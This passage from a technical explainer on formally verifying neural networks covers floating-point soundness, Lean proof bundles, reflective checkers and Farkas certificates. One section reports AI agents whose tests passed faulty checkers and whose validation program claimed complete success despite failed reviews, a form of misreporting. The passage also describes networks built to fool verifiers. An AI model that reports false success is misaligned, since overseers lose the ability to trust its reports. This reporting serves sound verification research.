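$$|h(a, b) + 2a - b| < 1.25.$$

The network takes readings that $e$ has rescaled from the range −4 to 4 metres to the range 0 to 1. The limits $-3.25$ and $3.25$ therefore become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and $2a - b$ becomes $16x_0 - 8x_1 - 4$. A solver has to show that every pair $x_0, x_1$ between the rescaled limits satisfies the inequality.

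This is easy to get wrong by hand. If someone took the original range to be −8 to 8 metres, the limits would be about 0.297 and 0.703. For the real controller, those limits correspond to readings within 1.625 metres, so the proof would cover only half the intended range, and nothing in the solver's input would look odd. The Vehicle language addresses this by having the user write $\Phi$ and $e$ once, in metres. Its compiler generates both the solver's queries and a training objective. Daggitt and colleagues have proved these two translations sound, but they haven't proved that the export to a proof assistant is correct.

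Vehicle also ties a proof to a specific network by storing a hash of the network's file, a short fingerprint that changes when the file does. If someone retrains the network, the proof no longer checks until they run the solver again. The solver handles only linear constraints, so Vehicle rejects specifications that multiply two unknowns. Another limitation is that Vehicle's semantics assume networks compute with real numbers.

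### Why a theorem about real numbers can fail on hardware

Over the real numbers, the SoftSign function, $x/(|x|+1)$, never decreases as $x$ grows, but Manino and colleagues give a counterexample in 32-bit floating point (float32). Neighbouring float32 numbers are one step of $2^{-20}$ apart between 8 and 16, and two steps apart between 16 and 32. Going from $x = 15$ to $x = 15 + 3 \cdot 2^{-20}$ raises the numerator by three steps. The denominator should also rise by three steps, from 16, but the nearest float32 numbers are two and four steps up, and the tie-breaking rule rounds it up to four. The result therefore falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994.

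In a network, thousands of rounding errors accumulate. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that this could invalidate a verifier's answers. They used MIPVerify, a verifier that is exact in principle, on 32 images from each of two datasets, and tested five ways PyTorch can compute the same network. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then searched for a nearby image that the network would classify differently. They found one in 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, although MIPVerify had ruled it out.

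Jia and Rinard reject verifying for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and claiming only 0.09999 to allow for numerical error, because nobody has proved that the error is smaller than the difference, and a network's weights can amplify it.

A more careful verifier solves only part of the problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish *theoretical* soundness, which concerns the real-valued function, from *practical* soundness, which concerns the outputs of the deployed program. They write the deployed specification as

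$$\forall x \in D \cap X,\ \ \forall z \in r(x; \theta, \mathcal{E}):\quad z \ge 0,$$

where $D$ is the region, $X$ the set of inputs that the machine can represent, and $r(x;\theta,\mathcal{E})$ the set of all margins that the environment $\mathcal{E}$ might produce. It is a set because parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order each time. In double precision, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0 from left to right, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on precision or on the order of addition, and none of the eight verifiers they tested was practically sound. Doing the verification in exact arithmetic wouldn't have helped, since the deployed program would still round.

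Those networks were built to deceive, but Murray also tested ordinary ones, using a certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness. For three normally trained networks, a search found no image within the standard distance of a certified test image that refuted its certificate. Murray then added large biases that cancel in exact arithmetic but not in float32. The networks barely changed in the certifier's exact arithmetic, but the search refuted 24, 204 and 370 of their certificates. So a theorem about real numbers is probably a good guide for a network that the user has trained, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this, and it isn't enough for a network from an untrusted source.

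### Choosing the arithmetic

A specification can use exact rational numbers. Every floating-point weight is a fraction, so a program can compute with the weights exactly, and the proof doesn't have to account for rounding. But the theorem then describes a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offers this. Exact arithmetic can also be slow. For the CIFAR-10 network, Murray puts the time to calculate one set of constants exactly at tens of hours, compared with 19.5 seconds in floating point with proven error bounds.

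Another option is a formal model of floating point, which defines every rounded operation in the proof assistant. George and colleagues include one for float32. It allows theorems about the rounded computation itself, provided the hardware follows the same rules and adds in the same order. In one of their experiments, a step in the search for a controller took 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds with this arithmetic. Applying general software verifiers to a network's C code is no easier. Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 examples, and on average they gave the correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%.

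The third option is to keep the theorem about real numbers and prove a margin for error. Murray starts from the float32 margin at $x_0$, written $\hat m(x_0)$. The real margin there differs from it by at most some $E_0$. Moving a distance of up to $\varepsilon$ lowers the real margin by at most $L\varepsilon$, where $L$ limits how fast the margin can change. At the new point, rounding can cost at most another $E_1$. The class is therefore safe if

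$$\hat m(x_0) - L\varepsilon - (E_0 + E_1) > 0$$

for every competing class. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, including a proof that no number overflows, though the program that computes the certificates is unverified Python. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified. The last column uses an extra run in double precision to tighten the error limits.

| Dataset | Assuming real arithmetic | With the float32 margin | With measurements |
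|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |

The EMNIST-ByClass and CIFAR-10 networks have the same architecture, so network size doesn't explain the difference. CIFAR-10 inputs are much larger relative to the perturbation, and the error limits grow with the inputs. The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

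Someone who can still choose the network can also pick one whose weights and intermediate values are all multiples of fixed, sufficiently coarse steps. Rounding to the nearest multiple then removes the error completely, so the verifier and the deployed program agree exactly. Jia and Rinard suggest this but note that researchers had studied such networks much less.

### Listing the assumptions

TorchLean's *Why Verification Matters* recommends claims of the form "checked artifact plus named assumptions implies a statement about the model". For a float32 image classifier, the assumptions might be:

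- The file that the system loads has the hash stored with the proof.
- The program divides each pixel value by 255 and does nothing else to it.
- The hardware rounds each operation to the nearest available number and doesn't replace very small results with zero.

The last of these looks like a formality, but TensorFlow, a widely used library, breaks it. Its float32 code does replace very small results with zero, so Murray ran the networks with different code. (Murray also extended the theory to cover this behaviour, but hasn't checked the extension in Rocq.)

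A theorem can also be vacuous because its assumptions are inconsistent. Suppose someone assumes that float32 addition agrees exactly with real addition. In a formal model of float32, $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, so the assumption implies that $1 = 0$, and every statement becomes provable.

### What nobody can specify yet

Nobody has a predicate on pixels for "contains a pedestrian", so a car's vision unit can't come with the proof it ideally would have, that it reports a pedestrian exactly when the image contains one. Anyone who had such a predicate in a form a computer could evaluate could use it instead of the network. Daggitt and colleagues say that their approach isn't easily applicable to computer vision or language, where correctness has no clear definition.

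Robustness is a partial substitute for proving that a detector reports every pedestrian. A proof can show that a network which reports a pedestrian in one photograph also does so for every image within $\varepsilon$ of it, but a person still has to decide whether the first report was right. Another option is to assume that the detector reports every pedestrian within 30 metres and prove that the car then stops in time. That theorem may well be provable, since it concerns distances and braking, not pixels. Proving the assumption for a real detector would require a mathematical account of how pedestrians turn into pixels in every kind of clothing, weather and light. Without one, the assumption rests on testing.

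## Building the bundle in a proof assistant

People can specify a positive margin over a range of inputs, although they can't specify "contains a pedestrian". The Lean code that turns a margin specification into a bundle fits on a page. In a simple example, a classifier has one input $x$ and two scores, each a multiple of $x$ plus a constant. A problem then consists of a range for $x$ and the four numbers that define the scores.

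```lean
structure Problem where
  (lo hi : Rat)    -- x lies between lo and hi
  (a b : Rat)      -- first score:  a * x + b
  (a' b' : Rat)    -- second score: a' * x + b'

abbrev Cert := Rat

def Spec (p : Problem) (c : Cert) : Prop :=
  p.lo ≤ p.hi ∧ 0 < c ∧
  ∀ x : Rat, p.lo ≤ x → x ≤ p.hi →
    c ≤ (p.a * x + p.b) - (p.a' * x + p.b')
```

A colon introduces a type, and `:=` introduces a definition. `Rat` is the type of fractions, which Lean adds and multiplies without rounding. The certificate is a single fraction, so `Cert` is another name for `Rat`. `Prop` is the type of mathematical statements, in which `∧` means "and", `∀` means "for every" and `→` means "implies". `p.lo` is the `lo` entry of the problem `p`.

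`Spec p c` is therefore the statement that the range isn't empty, that $c$ is positive, and that the first score exceeds the second by at least $c$ at every $x$ in the range. Without the first two conditions, an empty range or a sufficiently negative $c$ would satisfy the specification.

The checker can't try every $x$, so it looks only at the two ends of the range.

```lean
def bound (p : Problem) : Rat :=
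  (min (p.a * p.lo) (p.a * p.hi) + p.b) -
  (max (p.a' * p.lo) (p.a' * p.hi) + p.b')

def check (p : Problem) (c : Cert) : Bool :=
  p.lo ≤ p.hi && 0 < c && c ≤ bound p

theorem check_sound (p : Problem) (c : Cert)
    (h : check p c = true) : Spec p c := by
  ...
```

`bound` subtracts the highest possible value of the second score from the lowest possible value of the first. `check` returns a `Bool`, which is either `true` or `false`, and `&&` computes the "and" of two such values. The soundness theorem, `check_sound`, takes a proof `h` that `check` returned `true` and yields a proof of `Spec p c`.

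The dots stand for the following argument. If $x$ lies between `lo` and `hi`, then $ax$ lies between $a \cdot \text{lo}$ and $a \cdot \text{hi}$, in an order that depends on the sign of $a$. So the first score is at least the `min` term plus $b$, and similarly the second is at most the `max` term plus $b'$. Subtracting shows that the margin is at least `bound p`, which is at least $c$ because the check passed.

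### The function that returns a bundle

```lean
def certify (p : Problem) : Option {c : Cert // Spec p c} :=
  let c := produce p
  if h : check p c = true then
    some ⟨c, check_sound p c h⟩
  else
    none
```

In Lean, a bundle is a value of the subtype `{c : Cert // Spec p c}`, which pairs a certificate `c` with a proof of `Spec p c`. The Lean Language Reference recommends thinking of a subtype's members as ordinary values with proof obligations attached. Wrapping this type in `Option` allows for failure, so the result is either `some` bundle or `none`.

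The `let` line runs the producer and names its output `c`. `produce` can be any function from problems to fractions, and nobody has to prove anything about it. If the certificate comes from a program outside Lean, `c` becomes a second argument of `certify` and the remaining lines stay the same.

`if h :` gives the name `h` to a proof that the test succeeded, a record that most languages don't keep. This proof is available only in the `then` branch, where `check_sound p c h` converts it into a proof of the specification. The angle brackets pair that second proof with `c`. If someone deletes the test to save time, the code no longer compiles because `h` is undefined.

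### One margin that passes and one that doesn't

In the earlier margin example, $x$ ranges from 0.9 to 1.1 and the scores are $2x$ and $x + 0.4$, so `bound` is $1.8 - 1.5 = 0.3$. If the producer returns 0.3, the check passes and `certify` returns `some` with a bundle containing 3/10 and its proof. If a faulty producer returns 5, the check fails and `certify` returns `none`.

Now let $x$ range from 0 to 1, with scores $x$ and $x - 0.1$. The margin is 0.1 everywhere, so the first class always wins and a certificate of 0.1 would meet the specification. But the interval calculation bounds each score separately, as if the two could come from different values of $x$. The first score lies in $[0, 1]$ and the second in $[-0.1, 0.9]$, so `bound` is $0 - 0.9 = -0.9$. No positive $c$ can pass, and `certify` returns `none`.

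Swapping the scores makes the first class lose everywhere, by 0.1, and `certify` returns `none` again. So `none` means only that `certify` didn't prove the claim, and a caller can't tell whether the claim is false or the method was too weak. To distinguish these cases, a builder can add another result containing a specific $x$ in the range and a proof that the margin there isn't positive.

The method can improve without any change to `Spec` or to the code that uses bundles. A checker that subtracted the two formulas before bounding the result over the range would find the margin of 0.1, and methods with tighter bounds than intervals use this idea. Cutting the range into $k$ equal pieces is less elegant but also works. `bound` on each piece is then $0.1 - 1/k$, so 11 pieces are enough. Either change needs a new soundness theorem, and a checker that accepts pieces must also confirm that they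 cover the whole range.

### Proving the algorithm for every input

`certify` gets its proof by running a checker that someone has proved sound, a technique called *reflection*. Two alternatives are to prove the producer correct on every input and to have a program write out a complete proof for each result.

In the margin example, the argument for `check_sound` shows that `bound` never exceeds the true margin. If `Spec` didn't require $c$ to be positive, a function could return `bound p` with a proof for every problem with a non-empty range, without checking the bound. Requiring a positive $c$ rules this out, because some problems then have no valid certificate.

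An early example in machine learning is Certigrad, a system for training neural networks that Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, wrote in an early version of Lean. Training relies on gradients, which measure how the error changes when each weight changes. Some networks include random steps, and for these a program can only estimate the gradient from samples. The theorem is that the estimates are right on average:

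$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{bprop}(g,\theta,X)\bigr] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{cost}(g,X)\bigr],$$

where $g$ is the network, $\theta$ a weight, $X$ the randomly sampled values, and $\mathrm{bprop}$ the estimate. Checking results one at a time would have been no use here. A single sampled gradient is neither right nor wrong, so the claim only makes sense for the algorithm as a whole.

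Selsam and colleagues used the proof as a debugging tool. In a small example, a programmer writes $1/(1+e^x)$ as the derivative of $\log(1+e^x)$. Lean simplifies the claim until the programmer is left to prove

$$\frac{1}{1+e^x} = \frac{e^x}{1+e^x},$$

which is false for most $x$, and the right-hand side is the correct formula. For Certigrad itself they started from a placeholder that always returned zero and filled in code as the unfinished proof required it. They then wrote a faster version that stores intermediate results, and proving it equivalent exposed two mistakes in short, simple code.

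Writing the proof also revealed conditions missing from the specification. For example, every node of the network needs a unique name, and certain functions have to be differentiable or integrable. "Correct for every input" therefore means correct for every input that meets these conditions, and someone has to prove that a particular model meets them. Selsam and colleagues wrote a program that proves this for the model they trained.

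Since Lean checks such a proof once, during development, the proof adds no overhead when the program runs. On two processor cores, each pass through a set of handwritten digits took 7% longer than in TensorFlow. However, the theorem is about real numbers, while the running system used floating point and an unverified library for matrix operations.

In current work, George and colleagues prove that their gradient computation returns the exact derivative for any well-formed graph of operations, provided each operation's derivative rule is correct. ReLU has no derivative at 0, so graphs that contain it need extra conditions. TorchLean's proof that compiling a graph preserves its meaning doesn't yet cover graphs that use mean squared error, one of the most common measures of error in training.

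### A proof for each run, or a checker run on each result

The Lean project PBLean offers both remaining routes for the same certificates, and Szeider (2026) compares them. PBLean handles *pseudo-Boolean* constraints, which are linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. A solver that finds such constraints contradictory can log its reasoning in the VeriPB format, whose steps include adding two constraints, as well as dividing a constraint by a whole number and rounding up.

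A triangle is enough to show what a log contains. The claim is that one can't pick two of its three corners without picking two that are joined. Let $x_i$ be 1 if corner $i$ is picked, and let $\bar{x}_i = 1 - x_i$. The three edges give

$$\bar{x}_1 + \bar{x}_2 \ge 1, \qquad \bar{x}_2 + \bar{x}_3 \ge 1, \qquad \bar{x}_1 + \bar{x}_3 \ge 1.$$

Adding them gives $2\bar{x}_1 + 2\bar{x}_2 + 2\bar{x}_3 \ge 3$. Dividing by 2 and rounding up gives $\bar{x}_1 + \bar{x}_2 + \bar{x}_3 \ge 2$. Picking two corners means $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \ge 2$, and adding this to the previous inequality gives $3 \ge 4$, a contradiction.

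PBLean's direct method translates such a log into a *proof term*, the data structure that the kernel checks. Szeider proved 15 lemmas, such as "if two constraints hold, so does their sum", and the method applies one or more of them for each step of the log. Only the kernel has to be correct. However, the term grows with the log, and for problems with thousands of constraints it exhausts the computer's memory.

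The reflective method uses a checker that reads the log and returns `true` if it reaches a contradiction, and a theorem that the constraints are contradictory whenever the checker returns `true`. The theorem had to be proved only once, for a checker of about 2,500 lines. The proof for each new log, however long, consists of that theorem and the fact that the checker returned `true`.

The tests used Paley graphs, whose vertices are the remainders modulo a prime $p$. An edge joins two vertices if their difference is a nonzero square modulo $p$. The task was to prove an upper bound on how many vertices one can pick with no two joined. Szeider stopped any direct run that took more than 60 seconds.

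| Vertices | Lines in the log | Finding the answer | Proof term for each run | Proved checker, run as compiled code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 35 | 0.06 s | 1.2 s | 0.8 s |
| 29 | 233 | 0.05 s | 19.9 s | 0.9 s |
| 37 | 554 | 0.1 s | over 60 s | 1.3 s |
| 53 | 1,848 | 0.4 s | over 60 s | 3.5 s |
| 101 | 62,924 | 29 s | over 60 s | 200 s |

Reflection clearly scales better, but the comparison changes both the proof method and how the check is run. The kernel checks the proof terms, while the reflective checker runs as compiled code. The figures don't show how much of the gain would remain if the kernel evaluated the checker.

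CakePB, a verified checker that outputs only a verdict, checks the largest of these logs in under a second, about 200 times faster than PBLean. Szeider finds that PBLean's bottleneck is running the compiled checker, not the kernel's work on the theorem, so a faster checker with the same soundness theorem should close much of the gap. Szeider is therefore probably too pessimistic in describing the gap as what one must accept to get a Lean theorem.

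PBLean's theorems are also about the graphs themselves. A log shows only that a list of constraints is contradictory, and a mistake in writing the constraints can make them contradictory even when the original problem has a solution. PBLean therefore includes proofs that its translations from problems to constraints are correct. Because the results are ordinary theorems, they can be used to prove others. For instance, Szeider derives that a larger Paley graph can have a smaller limit, since the limit is 6 for the graph with 97 vertices and 5 for the graph with 101.

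### Who evaluates the check

A proof by reflection requires evidence that the checker returned `true`. Lean can produce this evidence in two ways, and both work for the first margin problem.

```lean
def p₁ : Problem := ⟨9/10, 11/10, 2, 0, 1, 2/5⟩

theorem margin₁ : Spec p₁ (3/10) :=
  check_sound p₁ (3/10) (by decide +kernel)
```

`by decide +kernel` proves `check p₁ (3/10) = true` by having the kernel evaluate the left-hand side. The kernel replaces each function by its definition and simplifies until it reaches `true` or `false`. This adds nothing to the trusted base, but it is much slower than running a compiled program. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, evaluation may also get stuck on functions whose recursion relies on a separate proof that they terminate. George and colleagues point out that the kernel cannot compute with Lean's built-in floating-point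 numbers at all. A checker meant for kernel evaluation should therefore use whole numbers or fractions and simple recursion.

With `by decide +native` instead, Lean compiles the check and runs it. If the result is `true`, Lean adds an axiom stating that the check equals `true`, and the kernel accepts this axiom without repeating the computation. If the compiled code returns `true` when the check is actually false, the axiom is false and can be used to prove anything.

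The trusted base therefore includes the compiler, and it can also include replacement functions. Lean lets a programmer attach a faster replacement to a function with the annotation `@[implemented_by]`. Theorems are about the original function, but the compiled program runs the replacement, and Lean doesn't require a proof that the two are equivalent. PBLean uses this annotation to replace the data structure that holds its constraints with a faster one. Szeider writes that this doesn't weaken the proof. That is true of the soundness theorem, but each result of a compiled run also depends on the replacement being equivalent to the original.

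Experts disagree about how much this matters. Mario Carneiro, a longtime contributor to Lean, objected that users were trusting not only the compiler but also "an unbounded set of extensions" to it (Carneiro, 2025, *ofReduceBool and all that*). The Lean Language Reference treats well-known tactics that use native evaluation internally as less of a concern, because the extra code they rely on is fixed and vetted. But it also states that, in general, every replacement in a library must be trusted.

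Up to version 4.28, which PBLean uses, Lean made all these computations depend on one general axiom about the compiler. Each computation now gets its own axiom, named after the theorem that uses it (announced in Breitner 2026, *Heads up*). Inspecting a proof's axioms therefore shows which computations must be trusted, but not which replacements ran during them.

Kernel evaluation is the obvious choice for a check as small as the margin example, but it may be impractical for a log of 60,000 lines. The builder then has to decide whether the recipient will accept a proof that relies on the compiler. The Lean Language Reference warns that external proof checkers can't confirm native results because they don't have Lean's compiler.

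### Why the proof disappears when the program runs

When `certify` runs as part of an ordinary compiled program, however, the compiler erases all types and proofs, according to Lean's *Special Types*. In memory, the bundle for the first margin problem is just the fraction 3/10.

Erasure is safe because a proof never affects what a program computes. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so no program can return different numbers for different proofs of it. `certify` uses `check_sound` to justify returning the value, and the kernel verifies this justification once, for every problem, before the program runs.

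As a result, bundles take no more run time than the check itself. But the kernel never checks the particular numbers that a running copy of `certify` handles. If the program writes 0.3 to a file, the recipient has only that number and the knowledge that it came from a program with a proved type, assuming the compiler translated the program correctly. To get a proof about that number, the recipient needs the problem and the certificate, and can then prove a theorem like `margin₁` on their own machine.

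### A checker for 3D boxes

TorchLean's *3d vision* applies the same pattern to a real detector, WildDet3D. Given a photograph, this network outputs a 3D box around an object, such as a cat, and a rectangle around the same object in the image. When the corners of the 3D box are projected into the image, they should land inside the rectangle.

The certificate consists of the image size, a tolerance, the camera's 3 × 4 matrix, the eight corners and the rectangle. For each corner, the checker multiplies the matrix by $(x, y, z, 1)$ to get three numbers. The last is the depth, and the checker divides the other two by it to get a pixel. In the published sample, the corner $(1, 1, 8)$ gives 2561, 1921 and 8, so it projects to pixel $(320.125, 240.125)$. This is inside the claimed rectangle, which runs from 319 to 321 across and from 239 to 241 down.

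The checker also requires every depth to be positive. If a sign error moved that corner behind the camera, to $(1, 1, -8)$, the same division would give $(319.875, 239.875)$. That pixel is also inside the rectangle, so a checker that tested only pixel coordinates would miss the error.

Lean accepted one certificate from WildDet3D and rejected another. The rejected one used the detector's own rectangle, and some projected corners fell outside it. The accepted one used a rectangle drawn around the projected corners, so its success mostly shows that the exporter and the checker handle the camera the same way. Checking this is still useful, because code that connects detectors to cameras often gets camera handling wrong. TorchLean's *BugZoo* cites bug reports from several vision libraries about mismatched camera conventions and swapped coordinates. It also states that an accepted certificate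 doesn't mean the detector is correct.

The soundness theorem, `checkCert_sound`, establishes less than `check_sound` does for margins, because the specification is a list of numerical comparisons and the checker computes those same comparisons. The theorem ensures that the code omits none of them, but it doesn't have to cover an infinite set of inputs.

The theorem in TorchLean's *Tensor-native 3D box camera certificates* also holds for any type of number that has the right operations. The program that reads certificates from files uses floating point, so it establishes only that the corners, as computed in floating-point arithmetic, are inside the rectangle. A stronger theorem covers every camera setting within given limits, but it assumes the usual laws of algebra, which floating-point numbers break.

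TorchLean's guide to verification reserves "proved" for theorems, "checked" for imported data that Lean recomputes or validates, and "assumed" for everything else. Here the link from the checker to the specification is proved, the exported box is checked, and the matrix is assumed to describe the camera that took the picture.

### Checkers that AI agents wrote

Most of the effort in reflection goes into writing a checker and proving it sound. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) gave this work to AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5. The agents wrote all the code and proofs, and no human reviewed them. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications.

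For most certificate formats, the agents built two checkers. They wrote the first in Isabelle, a proof assistant, and proved that if it accepts a certificate, the certificate's claim is true. The second is a faster Rust program, which they verified with Verus against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification. Once reviewers had approved a specification, the system did not let the agents working from it change it. The checkers cover several kinds of logic solver, including z3, which Verus depends on.

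The results were good. Verus had sent z3 3,726 questions while verifying 20 programs, and the checkers certified z3's answer to every one. These programs were the three Rust checkers and 17 examples that the project had written itself, so the figure doesn't predict coverage of other people's code. For another solver, clingo, both checkers accepted 15,662 of 15,693 runs. On large logs from SAT solvers, the Rust checker was as fast as the fastest unverified one on a single thread, so a soundness proof doesn't have to make a checker slow. (Philipp's timings come from one busy laptop and are only indicative.)

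Philipp measures the effort in lines of code, not hours or money. The agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust, and the human had about 5,100 lines of specification to review. Roughly 8,500 more lines, which read input files and print verdicts, are trusted without a proof or human review. Tests and comparisons between independent versions cover most of this code.

The agents' tests repeatedly passed faulty work. One version of a checker had a complete proof but printed "verified" whenever it rejected a log, because the proof did not cover the code that prints the verdict. When reviewers planted 18 errors in the program that reads certain solver questions, the agents' tests missed 15, three of which could have led to false results. The formal description of how Verus produces its questions failed four of six independent reviews, although the agents' validation program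 reported complete success every time. In the fourth review, a reviewer constructed a false claim that passed the entire system because two programs read the same symbol differently.

Philipp also planted defects to see what would stop them. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate. The tests found six weaknesses, all in the ordinary code and procedures around the checkers, such as the rules that protect specifications and detect skipped proofs. The project fixed them, and the planted defects no longer get through, although new variants might.

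Another experiment randomly altered the checkers' verified code and tested whether the proofs still held. The proofs failed for 396 of 492 altered versions. In 32 of the other 96, the change only made a checker reject more than it should, which a soundness theorem can't detect.

The new checkers also exposed bugs in established tools. Three widely used proof checkers accepted "proofs" that satisfiable formulas have no solution, and five solvers, including z3, gave wrong answers in some cases. Given a script that assumes $x = 1$, withdraws that assumption and then assumes $x = 2$, one of the five, Sundance, reported a contradiction and supplied a valid proof that $x$ can't be both. The verified checker accepted the proof because it received only Sundance's version of the problem. `certify` has the same weakness if an untrusted program supplies `p`, so the code that builds `p` from the user's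 network and range needs as much care as the checker.

Nearly all the agents ran the same model, so two agents working separately can still make the same mistake. The risk is limited for proofs, because the two checkers' proofs go through different software. Philipp acknowledges that specifications and the programs that read input have no such protection, and suggests using a second family of models for them.

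## Proofs from linear solvers: Farkas vectors and case-split trees

A counterexample needs no separate proof, because running the network once is enough to check it. In the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues rerun the network on the tool's input, always with the same software versions, and ignore the output values the tool reports. They also require the input to lie exactly within the allowed region. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside it, so in principle one tool could get credit for proving a claim and another for refuting the same claim.

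A verifier that finds no violation has no counterexample to show. For ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, even if the specification only limits each input and output to a range. So, as with SAT solver logs, there is no known guarantee that proofs that none exists stay short. Still, the case trees in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* rely on one simple step, adding up constraints until a contradiction appears.

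### Contradictions between linear constraints

To prove that no counterexample exists, one can list the constraints a counterexample would have to satisfy and show that they cannot all hold. Suppose the constraints are $p + q \le 1$, $p \ge 0.7$ and $q \ge 0.6$. Written with $\le$, the last two become $-p \le -0.7$ and $-q \le -0.6$. Adding all three gives $0 \le -0.3$, which is false, so no $p$ and $q$ satisfy all the constraints.

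In general, let $v$ be the variables and write the constraints as $Av \le b$, with one row per constraint. A *Farkas certificate* is a list $y$ of multipliers, one for each constraint, such that

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y^{\mathsf T}A = 0, \qquad y^{\mathsf T}b < 0.$$

In the example, $y$ is $(1, 1, 1)$. To see why such a $y$ rules out every solution, suppose some $v$ satisfied $Av \le b$. Multiplying an inequality by a number that isn't negative preserves it, so multiplying each constraint by its entry in $y$ and adding the results gives

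$$0 = (y^{\mathsf T}A)v = y^{\mathsf T}(Av) \le y^{\mathsf T}b < 0,$$

which is impossible. A checker that has $A$, $b$ and $y$ therefore needs only three steps:

1. Confirm that $y$ has one entry per constraint and that no entry is negative.
2. For each variable, multiply its coefficient in every constraint by that constraint's multiplier, and confirm that the total is exactly 0.
3. Multiply the right-hand sides in the same way and confirm that their total is negative.

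These steps involve only multiplication, addition and comparison, so a checker can easily use exact fractions, which prevents rounding errors from turning a zero into a negative number.

The Farkas lemma gives the converse, that a suitable $y$ exists whenever linear constraints have no common solution. The method is therefore complete for linear constraints, although a checker's soundness doesn't depend on the converse.

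*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) builds a system of proof rules on certificates of this kind, whose multipliers are all rational numbers. One rule proves a bound instead of a contradiction. If $y \ge 0$, $y^{\mathsf T}A = c^{\mathsf T}$ and $y^{\mathsf T}b \le \tau$, then $c^{\mathsf T}v \le \tau$ for every $v$ that satisfies the constraints. A verifier can use such a certificate to show that a ReLU's input is never positive in some region, so its output is 0 there.

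Certificates for bounds also avoid a problem with strict inequalities. In one of Gokavarapu's examples, the specification requires two hidden values to sum to at most 1/2. A counterexample would have a sum strictly greater than 1/2, but a Farkas certificate works with $\le$. The Farkas certificate therefore rules out only sums of 7/12 or more, not those between 1/2 and 7/12. A bound certificate showing that the sum is at most 1/2 proves the original claim. Anyone who receives a Farkas certificate should check which version of the violation it excludes.

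Gokavarapu also proves that if constraints on $d$ variables contradict each other, some Farkas certificate has at most $d + 1$ nonzero entries, however many constraints there are. The proof starts from any certificate and scales it so that its entries sum to 1. The entries then satisfy $d + 1$ equations, one for each variable and one for the sum. Among all $y \ge 0$ that satisfy these equations, the smallest value of $y^{\mathsf T}b$ occurs at a corner of the set, where at most $d + 1$ entries are nonzero. That value is no larger than the original certificate's, so it is still negative, and the corner is also a certificate.

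Proofs can still be large under this limit, because $d$ includes the variables inside the network as well as its inputs, and the fractions may have many digits. The limit also applies to only one contradiction, and a proof can need a great many. Gokavarapu reports no experiments.

### A network that needs a case split

A ReLU isn't a linear function, so a verifier has to replace it with linear constraints before it can use Farkas certificates. If the ReLU's input $s$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, its output $h$ satisfies

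$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge s, \qquad h \le \frac{u}{u-l}(s-l).$$

These constraints describe a triangle with corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph. If they rule out a counterexample, there is none. But the triangle also contains points that the ReLU never produces, so a solution to the constraints may not correspond to any real input.

Suppose a network has an input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Its output, $h_1 - h_2$, is always 0. Can a linear solver prove that the output never reaches 1/4?

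The triangle constraints alone can't prove this property. Their sloping upper side is $h \le (x+1)/2$, so at $x = 0$ each hidden value can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The solver can choose $h_1 = 1/2$ and $h_2 = 0$, which makes the output 1/2. Since the constraints have a solution, no Farkas certificate exists. The two units are always equal in the network, but the triangles don't include that constraint.

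Splitting at $x = 0$ solves the problem, because $h_1$ is exactly 0 when $x \le 0$ and exactly $x$ when $x \ge 0$. Each branch also includes the constraint that a counterexample would satisfy, $h_1 - h_2 \ge 1/4$, written as $h_2 - h_1 \le -1/4$.

| Branch | Constraints with a nonzero multiplier | Multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x \le 0$ | $h_1 \le 0$, $\;-h_2 \le 0$, $\;h_2 - h_1 \le -1/4$ | 1, 1, 1 | $0 \le -1/4$ |
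| $x \ge 0$ | $h_1 - x \le 0$, $\;x - h_2 \le 0$, $\;h_2 - h_1 \le -1/4$ | 1, 1, 1 | $0 \le -1/4$ |

The proof is a tree with one split and two leaves:

```
Can h1 - h2 reach 1/4 for some x in [-1, 1]?
├── x ≤ 0, so h1 = 0:  multipliers (1, 1, 1) give 0 ≤ -1/4
└── x ≥ 0, so h1 = x:  multipliers (1, 1, 1) give 0 ≤ -1/4
```

Besides checking the leaves, the checker must confirm that the branches cover every input and that the extra constraints in each branch follow from the ReLU. If a faulty verifier split the range into $x \le -0.1$ and $x \ge 0.1$, both leaves would still pass, but the proof would not cover the inputs in between.

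Two ReLUs have four combinations of zero and positive, but this tree has only two leaves. The proof uses $h_2 \ge 0$ and $h_2 \ge x$, which hold for every $x$, so it doesn't need to split on the second unit. Verifiers depend on avoiding unnecessary splits in this way.

### How Marabou builds its trees

Marabou represents a network as a system of linear equations with lower and upper bounds on every variable. For each ReLU with input $b$ and output $f$, it adds a variable $a = f - b$, which is never negative. The ReLU is inactive when $b \le 0$ and $f = 0$, and active when $b \ge 0$ and $a = 0$. A case split therefore only tightens bounds, so the equations stay the same throughout the tree.

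In the example, $x$ is the input to both ReLUs. With $o$ for the output, the equations are

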